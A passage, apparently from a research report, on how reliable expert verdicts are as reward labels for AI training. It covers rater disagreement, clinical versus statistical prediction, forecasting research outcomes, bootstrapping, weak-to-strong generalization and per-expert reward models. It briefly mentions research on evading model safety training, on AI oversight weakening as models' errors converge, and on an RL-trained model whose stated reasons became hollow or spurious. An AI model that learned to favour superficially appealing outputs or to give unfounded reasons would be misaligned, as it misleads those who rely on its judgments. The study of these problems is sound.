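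Some disagreements come from simple mistakes. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, and both had found the text confusing in another 6%. A second reading or a short discussion can correct these. Averaging more verdicts also reduces their effect, because most such mistakes are random.

Other disagreements come from missing information. In 9% of cases, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, which a developer could fix by supplying the papers. The psychiatrists had a similar problem, since they had to imagine the person receiving each response and may have imagined different people. The largest category, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Sometimes nobody has the missing information until someone runs the experiment. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their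 own narrow areas, where their expectations should be better informed.

Experts may also have the same facts and aims but apply different standards. Two reviewers might both want a proposal to be feasible but disagree about how much work fits into four months. Written guidance with worked examples can help. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* likewise suggests standardised criteria and specific training for the lesions on which its pathologists agreed least. If one expert is simply stricter than another, a developer can subtract each expert's average from their scores, or ask experts to choose between two answers instead of scoring them.

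The hardest disagreements are about values. In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and tractability. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while her partner disliked it because it was unoriginal. They understood each other but kept their rankings.

More discussion may only produce conformity in such cases. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because if A gives a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average of 3 represents a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin and keeping the ratings from each approach separate, which would also let a developer model the raters individually. They also suggest sending the most disputed items to a person instead of relying on an automatic score.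 Someone still has to decide whose values the system should follow, and developers who average the ratings make that decision without noticing.

The remaining 19% of the researchers' disagreements fitted none of the categories. The four kinds also overlap. For example, psychiatrists could be given one sentence of guidance on exactly what earns a 4 for boundaries, but whoever writes it has to decide whether an AI must always remind people that it is an AI. An overseer could try the easiest remedy first, by asking the experts to judge again, then giving them all the same information and then the same written rule. Disagreement that remains after all three is probably about values.

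### Food inspectors who worked in pairs

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial that tested whether this kind of peer discussion changes how experts judge when they return to working alone. In King County, Washington, half of the health department's food safety inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a colleague. Both inspectors scored health code violations independently and then discussed their differences. The department used the results to identify the most confusing rules and cover them in weekly training.

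Pairs of food inspectors who observed the same kitchen at the same time disagreed in 60% of inspections. In one restaurant, two inspectors saw staff make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether this was a violation. The model food code is nearly 800 pages long, and inspectors often agreed about the danger but cited different parts of the code. Many of their disagreements were therefore about standards, which guidance can address.

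Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Inspectors in the programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others and became more consistent with each other. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. Because the groups were randomly assigned and the inspectors worked alone, the result is better evidence of a lasting change than agreement at the end of a discussion would be.

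Inspectors still differed substantially, however, and the method may not work as well elsewhere. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (2020) reports a later randomised trial of scientific peer review for patent applications, which had weaker results and higher costs than expected.

### Consistency without a check on accuracy

The inspectors in the trial became stricter and more alike in their judgments, but it is unknown whether they became more accurate, because nobody had an independent record of the actual violations. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports mixed evidence on whether inspection scores are related to outbreaks of foodborne illness.

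Low agreement does limit how accurate the raters can be overall. If each verdict comes from a randomly chosen rater, the correlation between the verdicts and the true quality of the work cannot exceed the square root of the single-rater ICC. The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269, so the limit is about 0.52. One of the three could still be an excellent judge whom the others contradict, but no one could tell which one from their scores alone.

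Experts can agree closely and still be wrong, as the case of the aether showed. The specialists in Xie and colleagues' study agreed closely about patients' "syndromes", the patterns of symptoms that guide treatment in traditional Chinese medicine, with an ICC of 0.892 for the panel. People who learned the same system would probably agree on its categories even if those categories did not help predict which patients will recover.

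## Studies that check expert verdicts against outcomes

Researchers could test whether the specialists' syndromes predict recovery by following the patients. Such a study compares verdicts with outcome labels, so it measures validity and not only agreement between experts. Psychologists have run studies of this kind for over 70 years, and they have split into one group that doubts experts and another that admires them.

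### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only some of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*).

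*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. The tasks included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts and job turnover.

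Formulas owe much of this advantage to consistency. A formula always gives the same answer for the same case, which a clinician often fails to do, and even a formula fitted to a clinician's own past judgments can beat her. Formulas can also consistently use cues too weak for a person to notice. Kahneman and Klein add that the studies have not shown clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula detected. The formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians, which suggests that the outcomes were hard to predict.

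A formula also needs a list of relevant variables, many similar cases and a measurable outcome. A formula for research proposals, for example, would need a rating of each proposal's novelty, which would probably come from an expert. The studies therefore support using a formula to combine an expert's judgments more than they support replacing the expert.

### Firefighters and nurses

A fire lieutenant took his crew into a two-storey house and sprayed the flames in the living room, but the fire did not react. The room became hotter and oddly quiet. According to Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, the lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed a minute after they had gathered outside.

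The story comes from Gary Klein's research. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult fires they had commanded. The interviews covered 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. Commanders showed signs of comparing options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually worked for it.

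This study examined how commanders decide and did not score their decisions against what happened to the fires. A study of nurses in newborn intensive care units comes closer to checking judgments against outcomes. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports that there were 22 nurses, with an average of 13 years' experience.

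The researchers identified cues to infection by asking nurses about particular babies. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, which became the basis of a training programme. But interviews about remembered cases cannot show how often a nurse suspected an infection that never developed. A developer would need that false positive rate to calculate Youden's *J* for her judgments.

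### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuition and Klein on its successes. When they worked through their differences together, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

1. The environment contains stable cues, so that what the expert can observe is reliably related to what happens next.
2. The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

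A nurse watching babies for infection meets both conditions. Infection produces early signs that are much the same from one baby to the next. The nurse also sees many sick babies and soon learns, from the blood test or from how the baby does, whether she was right.

Long-range political forecasting lacks both stable cues and prompt feedback. Large historical events depend on too many accidents for stable cues to exist, and a forecaster who predicts a government's fate ten years ahead waits ten years for one piece of feedback. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on such forecasts, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

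An expert's confidence does not distinguish accurate verdicts from inaccurate ones. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt certain. The AI safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed more when they felt strongly, but this is not evidence that their strong preferences were right.

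A person can also be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, are better at checking accounts than at noticing signs of fraud. A reviewer of research proposals might judge well whether an experiment will run, because she has seen dozens fail within weeks, but judge poorly whether anyone will care about the result in ten years. A developer should therefore test an expert on the exact judgment that will become the reward.

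### Predicting which research idea works better

Researchers get feedback on their ideas slowly, and only on the few they pursue. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well researchers can predict results. For each question, they read descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and picked the one they thought had done better. The ideas and results came from published conference papers. The correct answer was the idea that had won on more benchmarks, and every pair was compared on at least three.

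Twenty-five experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs of ideas, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. The majority of five picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected from guessing.

The experts agreed too little on these pairs for their verdicts to count as reliable but invalid. Individual experts matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counted towards that majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 68.75% of the time, so the experts' agreement was only about a fifth of the way from coin-tossing to unanimity.

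Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic after the fact, and these five together scored 60.0%. This is not evidence of skill either, because the topics averaged nine pairs each, and the best of five people guessing independently at random on nine pairs would average about 69%.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, connected it to a search tool for older papers, and compared it with the experts. The model was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and on 77% of the full test set of 1,585. With only 45 pairs, the experts' score and the model's each have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The model got seven more pairs right than the experts, which is too few to establish that it beats them. The evidence that the model can predict outcomes at all is much stronger, because its score on the full test has a margin of error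 of only about 2 points.

The experts spent only a few minutes reading short summaries, so the test measured their first impressions, much like the quick labelling tasks described earlier. Those impressions included at least one systematic error. When the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the worse one, its complexity often misled the experts but not the model.

### Learning from outcomes without reasons

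Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In one, the model learned only which idea had won. In the other, it learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, made a similar comparison with a much smaller model and 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. (The ICLR 2026 conference lists this work as *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*.)

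| Training | Wen and colleagues (GPT-4.1) | Mule and colleagues (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 20.1% |
| Outcome labels alone | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 48.0% | 37.5% |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning on outcomes | (not tested) | 71.4% |

The two columns come from different test sets. In both, a model got credit for a pair only if it gave the right answer with the ideas in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that stuck to its first guess would score 50%. The experts saw each pair only once, so the scoring was stricter for the models.

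In both studies, bare labels worked very well and written reasoning did badly. But neither study tested the reasons human experts give when judging an idea in advance. The reasoning in the first study was GPT-4.1's own, and the researchers kept only the samples that ended in the right answer. With two options, a bad argument ends in the right answer about half the time, so this filter probably kept many bad arguments. The smaller model had 10,619 labelled pairs but only 170 examples of reasoning, which another model had extracted from the papers. Another attempt used 2,738 examples written by GPT-5 and did even worse, at 25.5%, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the poor results.

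Reinforcement learning on outcomes restored most of the accuracy, but not always the quality of the reasoning. One version of the small model stopped giving reasons and still scored 72.7%. Another came to prefer ideas for being "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates, and scored 71.4%. As with the chick sexers, good predictions evidently did not depend on good stated reasons.

Mule and colleagues also tried their models on the earlier study's test set, where the best one scored 67.5% without further training, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. On leaderboards outside language processing, however, it scored only 49.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 46.0%.

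Newer models can predict some experimental results without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five of them the code for a machine-learning task, its current score and a proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half the variation in the results. Prediction was easier in one respect, because the researchers had asked for half the changes to be designed to worsen the score.

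If a model can predict research results from a description, then the description contains usable cues, and research outcomes, unlike the distant political future, meet the first of the two conditions for trusting intuition. Experts more likely fall short on the second. The trained GPT-4.1 learned from the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons, and no researcher gets feedback on anything like that scale.

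### Carrying out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) checked expert verdicts on research proposals by having people do the research. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas from human researchers and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which, and had preferred the AI's. In this study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within topics they knew. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

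| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ones, but with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, that difference could be due to chance. The first reviewers had systematically overrated the AI ideas in particular. The people who carried out the AI ideas worked fewer hours on average (94 against 113), but reviewers rated their code equally good and equally faithful to the original idea.

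The direction of the overrating matters more to a developer than its cause, because a reward model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to favour whatever made the AI's proposals look good on paper. Within each group, the first scores also correlated only weakly with the later ones in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the others.

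The second set of scores also consists of expert verdicts, so it is not a pure outcome label. But the later reviewers could see experimental results, which gave them a much firmer basis for judging whether an idea worked.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

In medicine, an outcome label can reveal something that experts' grading leaves out. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis by looking for standard signs on an X-ray. Black patients, and patients with less money or education, report more pain than others with the same grade. One possible explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain.

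Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, instead of predicting the grade a radiologist would give (*An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, 2021). The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%. Because the model used only the X-rays, much of the unexplained pain seems to have had a cause in the knee that was visible on the X-rays but that the standard grades did not cover.

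That conclusion assumes that the model was detecting damage and not something else in the image that indicated who the patient was. Patients' reports of pain are also subjective, but they are closer to the goal of treatment than a grade is, because relieving pain is a large part of that goal. A model trained on radiologists' grades would have learned to overlook the same things the radiologists did.

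### Errors in experts' answer keys

Experts can supply wrong answers even to questions that have definite ones. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from specialists in each area. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The AI agent GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50.

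The researchers had initially marked several more of the agent's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the agent's.

Such errors are common in older tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six well-known sets of physics problems. In three sets drawn from public sources, they checked 152 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed and attributed only four of the failures to the model. Automatic graders caused many of the rest. One rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity as √6P/18. Other problems had faulty questions or wrong answers in the key.

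The clearest evidence comes from 50 condensed matter theory problems written by specialists. Physicists corrected the question or the reference answer in 29 of them and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes, under the same grading method.

In both projects, people found the errors because a model's answer differed from the answer key and a physicist could then rework the calculation. When a model and an expert choose different research proposals, there is no comparable calculation to rework. A developer who treats the expert's choice as correct will record the model's choice as a mistake, even if it was the better one.

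### How outcome checks can mislead

An outcome is often a proxy for the quality that matters. An idea can win on more benchmarks than another and still be less important. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that score research ideas, uses conference decisions and citations as a proxy for an idea's quality. To check the proxy, two people ranked anonymous summaries of the ideas in 200 test cases and settled their differences by discussion. Their top choice matched the proxy's in 84.5% of cases.

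This looks much better than the 48.9% that experts achieved against experimental results. The two sets of ideas differ in many ways, but the kind of label probably also contributes to the gap. A conference decision is itself an expert verdict, so agreement with it may only show that readers and reviewers like the same things.

Selective follow-up is another problem. Suppose a reviewer approves 30 of 100 proposals, a funder pays for those 30, and 18 of them succeed. This 60% success rate doesn't show whether she can pick out the better proposals, because nobody knows how many of the other 70 would have succeeded. If 42 would have, the rejected proposals were just as good as the approved ones and her *J* is zero. If only 7 would have, her *J* is 0.56. The funder could find out roughly which is true by also paying for ten of the rejected proposals, chosen at random. About six would succeed in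 the first case and one in the second.

The corrections to answer keys have a similar gap. On four of the six physics sets, the experts checked only problems that the model had failed at every attempt, so they did not check problems where the key was wrong and the model made the same mistake. Dropping flawed problems from among the failures also raises a score automatically, so the results on those sets probably overstate the improvement.

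An expert's verdict can cause the outcome it predicts. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a reviewer's approval can bring a project money, good staff and attention, all of which help it succeed. Assigning projects at random, as Si and colleagues did, prevents this.

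Finally, outcomes can take months or years to arrive, and by then the cues that predicted success may have changed. Developers can use quicker results, such as a small pilot experiment, but these are again only proxies. Good outcome labels also take a lot of researchers' time. At 103 hours per idea, testing 10,000 proposals would take more than a million hours, so a developer training a policy on research proposals could check only a small sample of them.

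## Tests of models trained to imitate an expert's verdicts

Outcomes are hard to collect, so a developer would like to improve on an expert's verdicts without them. A formula fitted only to a clinician's judgments can be more accurate than the clinician, and psychologists have studied when and why this happens.

### Linear models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist had rated 861 patients using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of these scores to each psychologist's ratings, as in policy capturing, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then used the diagnoses to compare the psychologists' accuracy with that of their models.

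On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31. The gain is small but consistent, since 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were trained to imitate. Models fitted to one-seventh of the patients and tested on the rest were still more accurate 79% of the time.

Goldberg attributes the gain to consistency. A psychologist's ratings of the same profile vary from day to day. This variation does not depend on the questionnaire scores, so the fitted formula leaves it out. Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a model of her own judgments.

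Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of that average reached 0.33, so modelling added no accuracy once averaging had removed most of the random error. But the model can rate new cases with almost no effort, without the panel having to read them.

The study also found no relation between how well a formula predicted a psychologist's ratings and how accurate those ratings were, so this kind of predictability cannot be used to choose experts.

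### The lens model equation

The lens model equation shows when a linear model will beat the judge it imitates. Suppose a reviewer judges proposals that have ratings for novelty, feasibility and track record, which psychologists call cues. Her accuracy *r*, meaning the correlation between her verdicts and the outcomes, is

*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are.
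- *R*ₛ is the correlation between her verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts those. It measures how closely she follows a linear formula.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high if she weights the cues much as she should.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she tends to be right when she departs from her own formula.

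The linear model of the reviewer has an accuracy of *G* · *R*ₑ. It applies her weights with perfect consistency but leaves out any valid knowledge that *C* measures.

If *G*, *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are all 0.8 and *C* is zero, the reviewer's accuracy is 0.8³, or 0.512, and her model's is 0.8², or 0.64. A positive *C* raises her accuracy by 0.6 × 0.6 × *C*, or 0.36*C*, so she needs a *C* above about 0.36 to make up the difference of 0.128 and beat her model. She might do this by noticing that a hypothesis conflicts with a result from another field, which none of the three ratings covers. She might also use a valid rule that is not a weighted sum, such as rejecting any infeasible hypothesis. A low *R*ₛ therefore does not always mean that she is careless.

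These round numbers are realistic. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average, *G* was 0.81, *R*ₑ was 0.79, *R*ₛ was 0.80 and *C* was 0.05. The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for linear models of their judgments. The 2008 journal version covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

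The averages combine experts and novices, whose results differ in a way that matters for tacit knowledge. *C* averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. With each group's average values, the equation gives the model a lead of about 0.02 over experts and 0.13 over novices. This comparison is rough because the two groups mostly did different tasks.

*C* was also higher when judges had to find and assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenters supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' formulas. Someone reading a full research proposal must also find and assess the cues herself, so a linear model of her verdicts might lose more than these averages suggest.

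In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people seldom get it in practice. Models beat judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average lead of 0.07. The lead was 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices. After corrections for measurement error and similar problems, on a somewhat smaller set of tasks, the lead was instead larger over experts (0.22) than over novices (0.17). In the only study where experts and novices did the same tasks, forecasting temperature and rainfall, the models were no more accurate than the people they imitated.

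### How much the expert's weights matter

A model that beats an expert has not necessarily captured her skill. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random, except that each cue had to count in the expected direction. Higher test scores, for example, always raised the prediction.

| What people judged | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
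|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The figures are average correlations with the right answers. Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every study. The exact weights matter little when each cue is weighted in the right direction. For example, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated.

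Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they observe. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the coded features did. A developer who collects only overall verdicts might likewise miss useful information that the experts noticed, although finding the formula in this study required data on how long the patients lived.

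Bootstrapping can also fail for technical reasons, such as how the inputs are scaled. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right about 74% of the firms, and linear models trained to imitate them were right about 72%. Many of the financial ratios used as inputs had very uneven distributions. After Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the loan officers they imitated.

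### What a neural network keeps

A neural network that reads the whole proposal does not need a list of cues and can learn rules that are not weighted sums. It can therefore recover some of the valid knowledge that a linear model loses, but it can also learn more complicated mistakes.

With enough verdicts, a network learns to predict the average verdict the expert would give to a certain kind of work. Her random errors cancel out in that average, but her systematic errors remain. Suppose two experts judge proposals whose true quality has a variance of 1, and both also favour fluent writing, which is unrelated to quality.

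| | Variance from fluency | Variance from random error | Expert's accuracy | Accuracy of an ideal student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Expert B | 1.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The two experts are equally accurate, but only A's student becomes more accurate than its teacher. B would give exactly the same scores if she judged the proposals again, so a developer who checked only reliability would choose her, even though her student is worse. Real students also fall short of the ideal, because a network trained on too few examples can memorise individual random errors instead of averaging them out.

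In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a student can surpass a much less capable teacher. A small language model played the part of the human expert. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

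PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It did better when the training also reinforced its confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels.

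The results were much worse for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task most like learning from expert verdicts. Students trained in the ordinary way recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because language models learn so much about human judgment from their training text. A student that can predict its teacher's mistakes is more likely to reproduce them.

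*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that students gained more when they and their teachers knew different things. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes an AI teacher less useful for correcting an AI student. This fits the example of the two experts, because a student has no reason to reject an error that it would make itself.

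All these tests needed correct answers to show that the student model had surpassed its teacher. A developer who has no correct answers can still ask the expert to rejudge the proposals on which she and the model disagreed, once she has forgotten them. If most of her new verdicts match the model's, her first ones were probably slips. If she repeats her original verdicts, she may be applying knowledge or a bias that the model has not learned.

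### Models of one researcher's taste

Averaging across experts reduces their individual biases as well as random error. If one reviewer overrates mathematics and another overrates large datasets, their biases partly cancel in the average, whereas a model of either reviewer keeps that reviewer's bias in full. This favours modelling the panel when the question has a right answer. When experts want different things, as the psychiatrists did, the case for separate models is stronger.

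*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters, two PhD researchers and three AI models. All five rated the same 2,000 research ideas, which language models had written in response to 400 real requests. The paper then tested how often each reward model could tell which of two ideas a rater preferred, using requests left out of its training.

| Whose preferences | Reward model trained on their own ratings | Trained on the other PhD researcher's | Trained on an AI rater's |
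|---|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| Second PhD researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Each person's own model did best, but the other person's model was only two to five percentage points behind. Replacing a human's ratings with an AI's lowered performance much more. Some of that drop may come from the format, because the AI raters scored several qualities separately and their reward models also took a literature review as input.

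Gu and colleagues next used each reward model to train a small policy that writes research ideas. The PhD researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Neither result clearly differs from an even split. The AI raters also preferred their own policy to those trained for other AI raters. The researchers did not make that comparison, so it is unknown whether a researcher would prefer her own policy to a colleague's.

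The reward model of taste worked better in the full system, where a second model penalised ideas for faults such as being infeasible or misrepresenting earlier work. When the researchers removed those penalties from the policy trained for one AI rater, that rater preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. Removing the taste model instead did less damage, with the full system winning 51 of 76.

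Few experts will rate 2,000 ideas, but in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum-computing researchers. The team started with a general model that weighs six criteria, including novelty, depth and importance. The model had learned from a panel of AI judges that were given evidence from after the proposals were written. The team then used each researcher's comparisons to adjust the weights and add personal rules for particular situations.

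On ten further comparisons per researcher, the personalised models scored 0.693 and the general model scored 0.680. The score counts a prediction only if the model makes it with the proposals in both orders, and gives more weight to choices the researcher felt sure of. The difference is about one comparison out of 70, so the study gives little evidence that 15 verdicts are enough to capture an individual's taste.

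The average can still be wrong about particular people. Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs of proposals, so a single model for both must be wrong about one of them on each of those pairs, however much data it has. The personalised models recovered more of these conflicting choices when they included personal rules than when they only adjusted the weights.

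Both studies measure how well a model predicts or satisfies a researcher's preferences. Neither carried out the ideas, so they cannot show whether her taste was good or whether the model improved on it.

### Whose judgment counts

Once a developer has verdicts from several experts, one option is to give more weight to the reliable ones. Huang and colleagues do this by first estimating each rater's reliability with the Dawid–Skene method. They then measure how strongly the reliable raters agree about each pair of answers, and make the pairs with more agreement count for more in training. A unanimous vote of five raters has an agreement score *s* of 1, while a vote of 3 to 2 among equally reliable raters has a score of 0.03. The weight of the pair is

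½ (1 + tanh(*s* / λ))

where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. At λ = 1, the unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and the disputed one 0.51. The formula never gives a weight below one half, so it reduces the influence of disputed pairs without removing them.

This makes sense if raters disagree because some are careless. The method assumes that each pair has one true underlying preference, although Huang and colleagues describe that preference as a statistical summary, not the only correct answer. This assumption makes a careful expert with unusual aims look unreliable. For example, the psychiatrist who wanted chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI would probably have lost influence for being outvoted.

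In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict whether each annotator would label an online comment toxic. The user specifies a jury, such as one with a certain number of women or Black members, and the system predicts how annotators who fit that description would vote. When practitioners composed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

Modeling each expert separately lets a developer change the panel without collecting every verdict again. It also shows which decisions depend on who is on the panel. If outcomes become known later, the developer can check each expert's model against them and give the accurate models more weight. However, each expert has to supply enough verdicts to train a useful model, and a predicted vote can differ from the one the expert would have cast.

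Outcomes cannot settle disagreements about values, such as whether to prefer a safe project to an original one. A funder can reasonably decide whose values to follow for its own grants. The developer of a chatbot that gives mental health advice to the public has less right to choose one psychiatrist's approach for everyone. The developer should at least disclose whose verdicts the system follows and how it weights them.

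## Training experiments with rubrics and with overall preferences

After choosing the experts, a developer has to decide whether to ask them for overall verdicts or for written criteria that a model can apply. Exam boards face the same choice when they mark essays, and education researchers have studied it since the 1990s.

### Comparing scripts without a mark scheme

In comparative judgment, an examiner reads two scripts and decides which is better, without using a mark scheme or giving marks. After many examiners have compared many pairs, a program fits the Bradley–Terry model to their choices, much as in training a reward model, and gives each script a score. An examiner's strictness doesn't bias the scores, because it applies to both scripts in a pair. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) note in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that the method is especially useful for qualities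 that are hard to specify, such as conceptual understanding.

Jones and Alcock (2013), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, had 194 first-year mathematics students compare one another's answers to a calculus test. Two random groups of students produced similar results, which also agreed well with experts' assessments and with marks from other tests. Jones and Wheadon (2015) got acceptable results from another exercise of this kind, in which judges compared pieces of work without written criteria, but poor results when the judges rated each piece separately.

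Researchers usually measure the reliability of the resulting scale as

(variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

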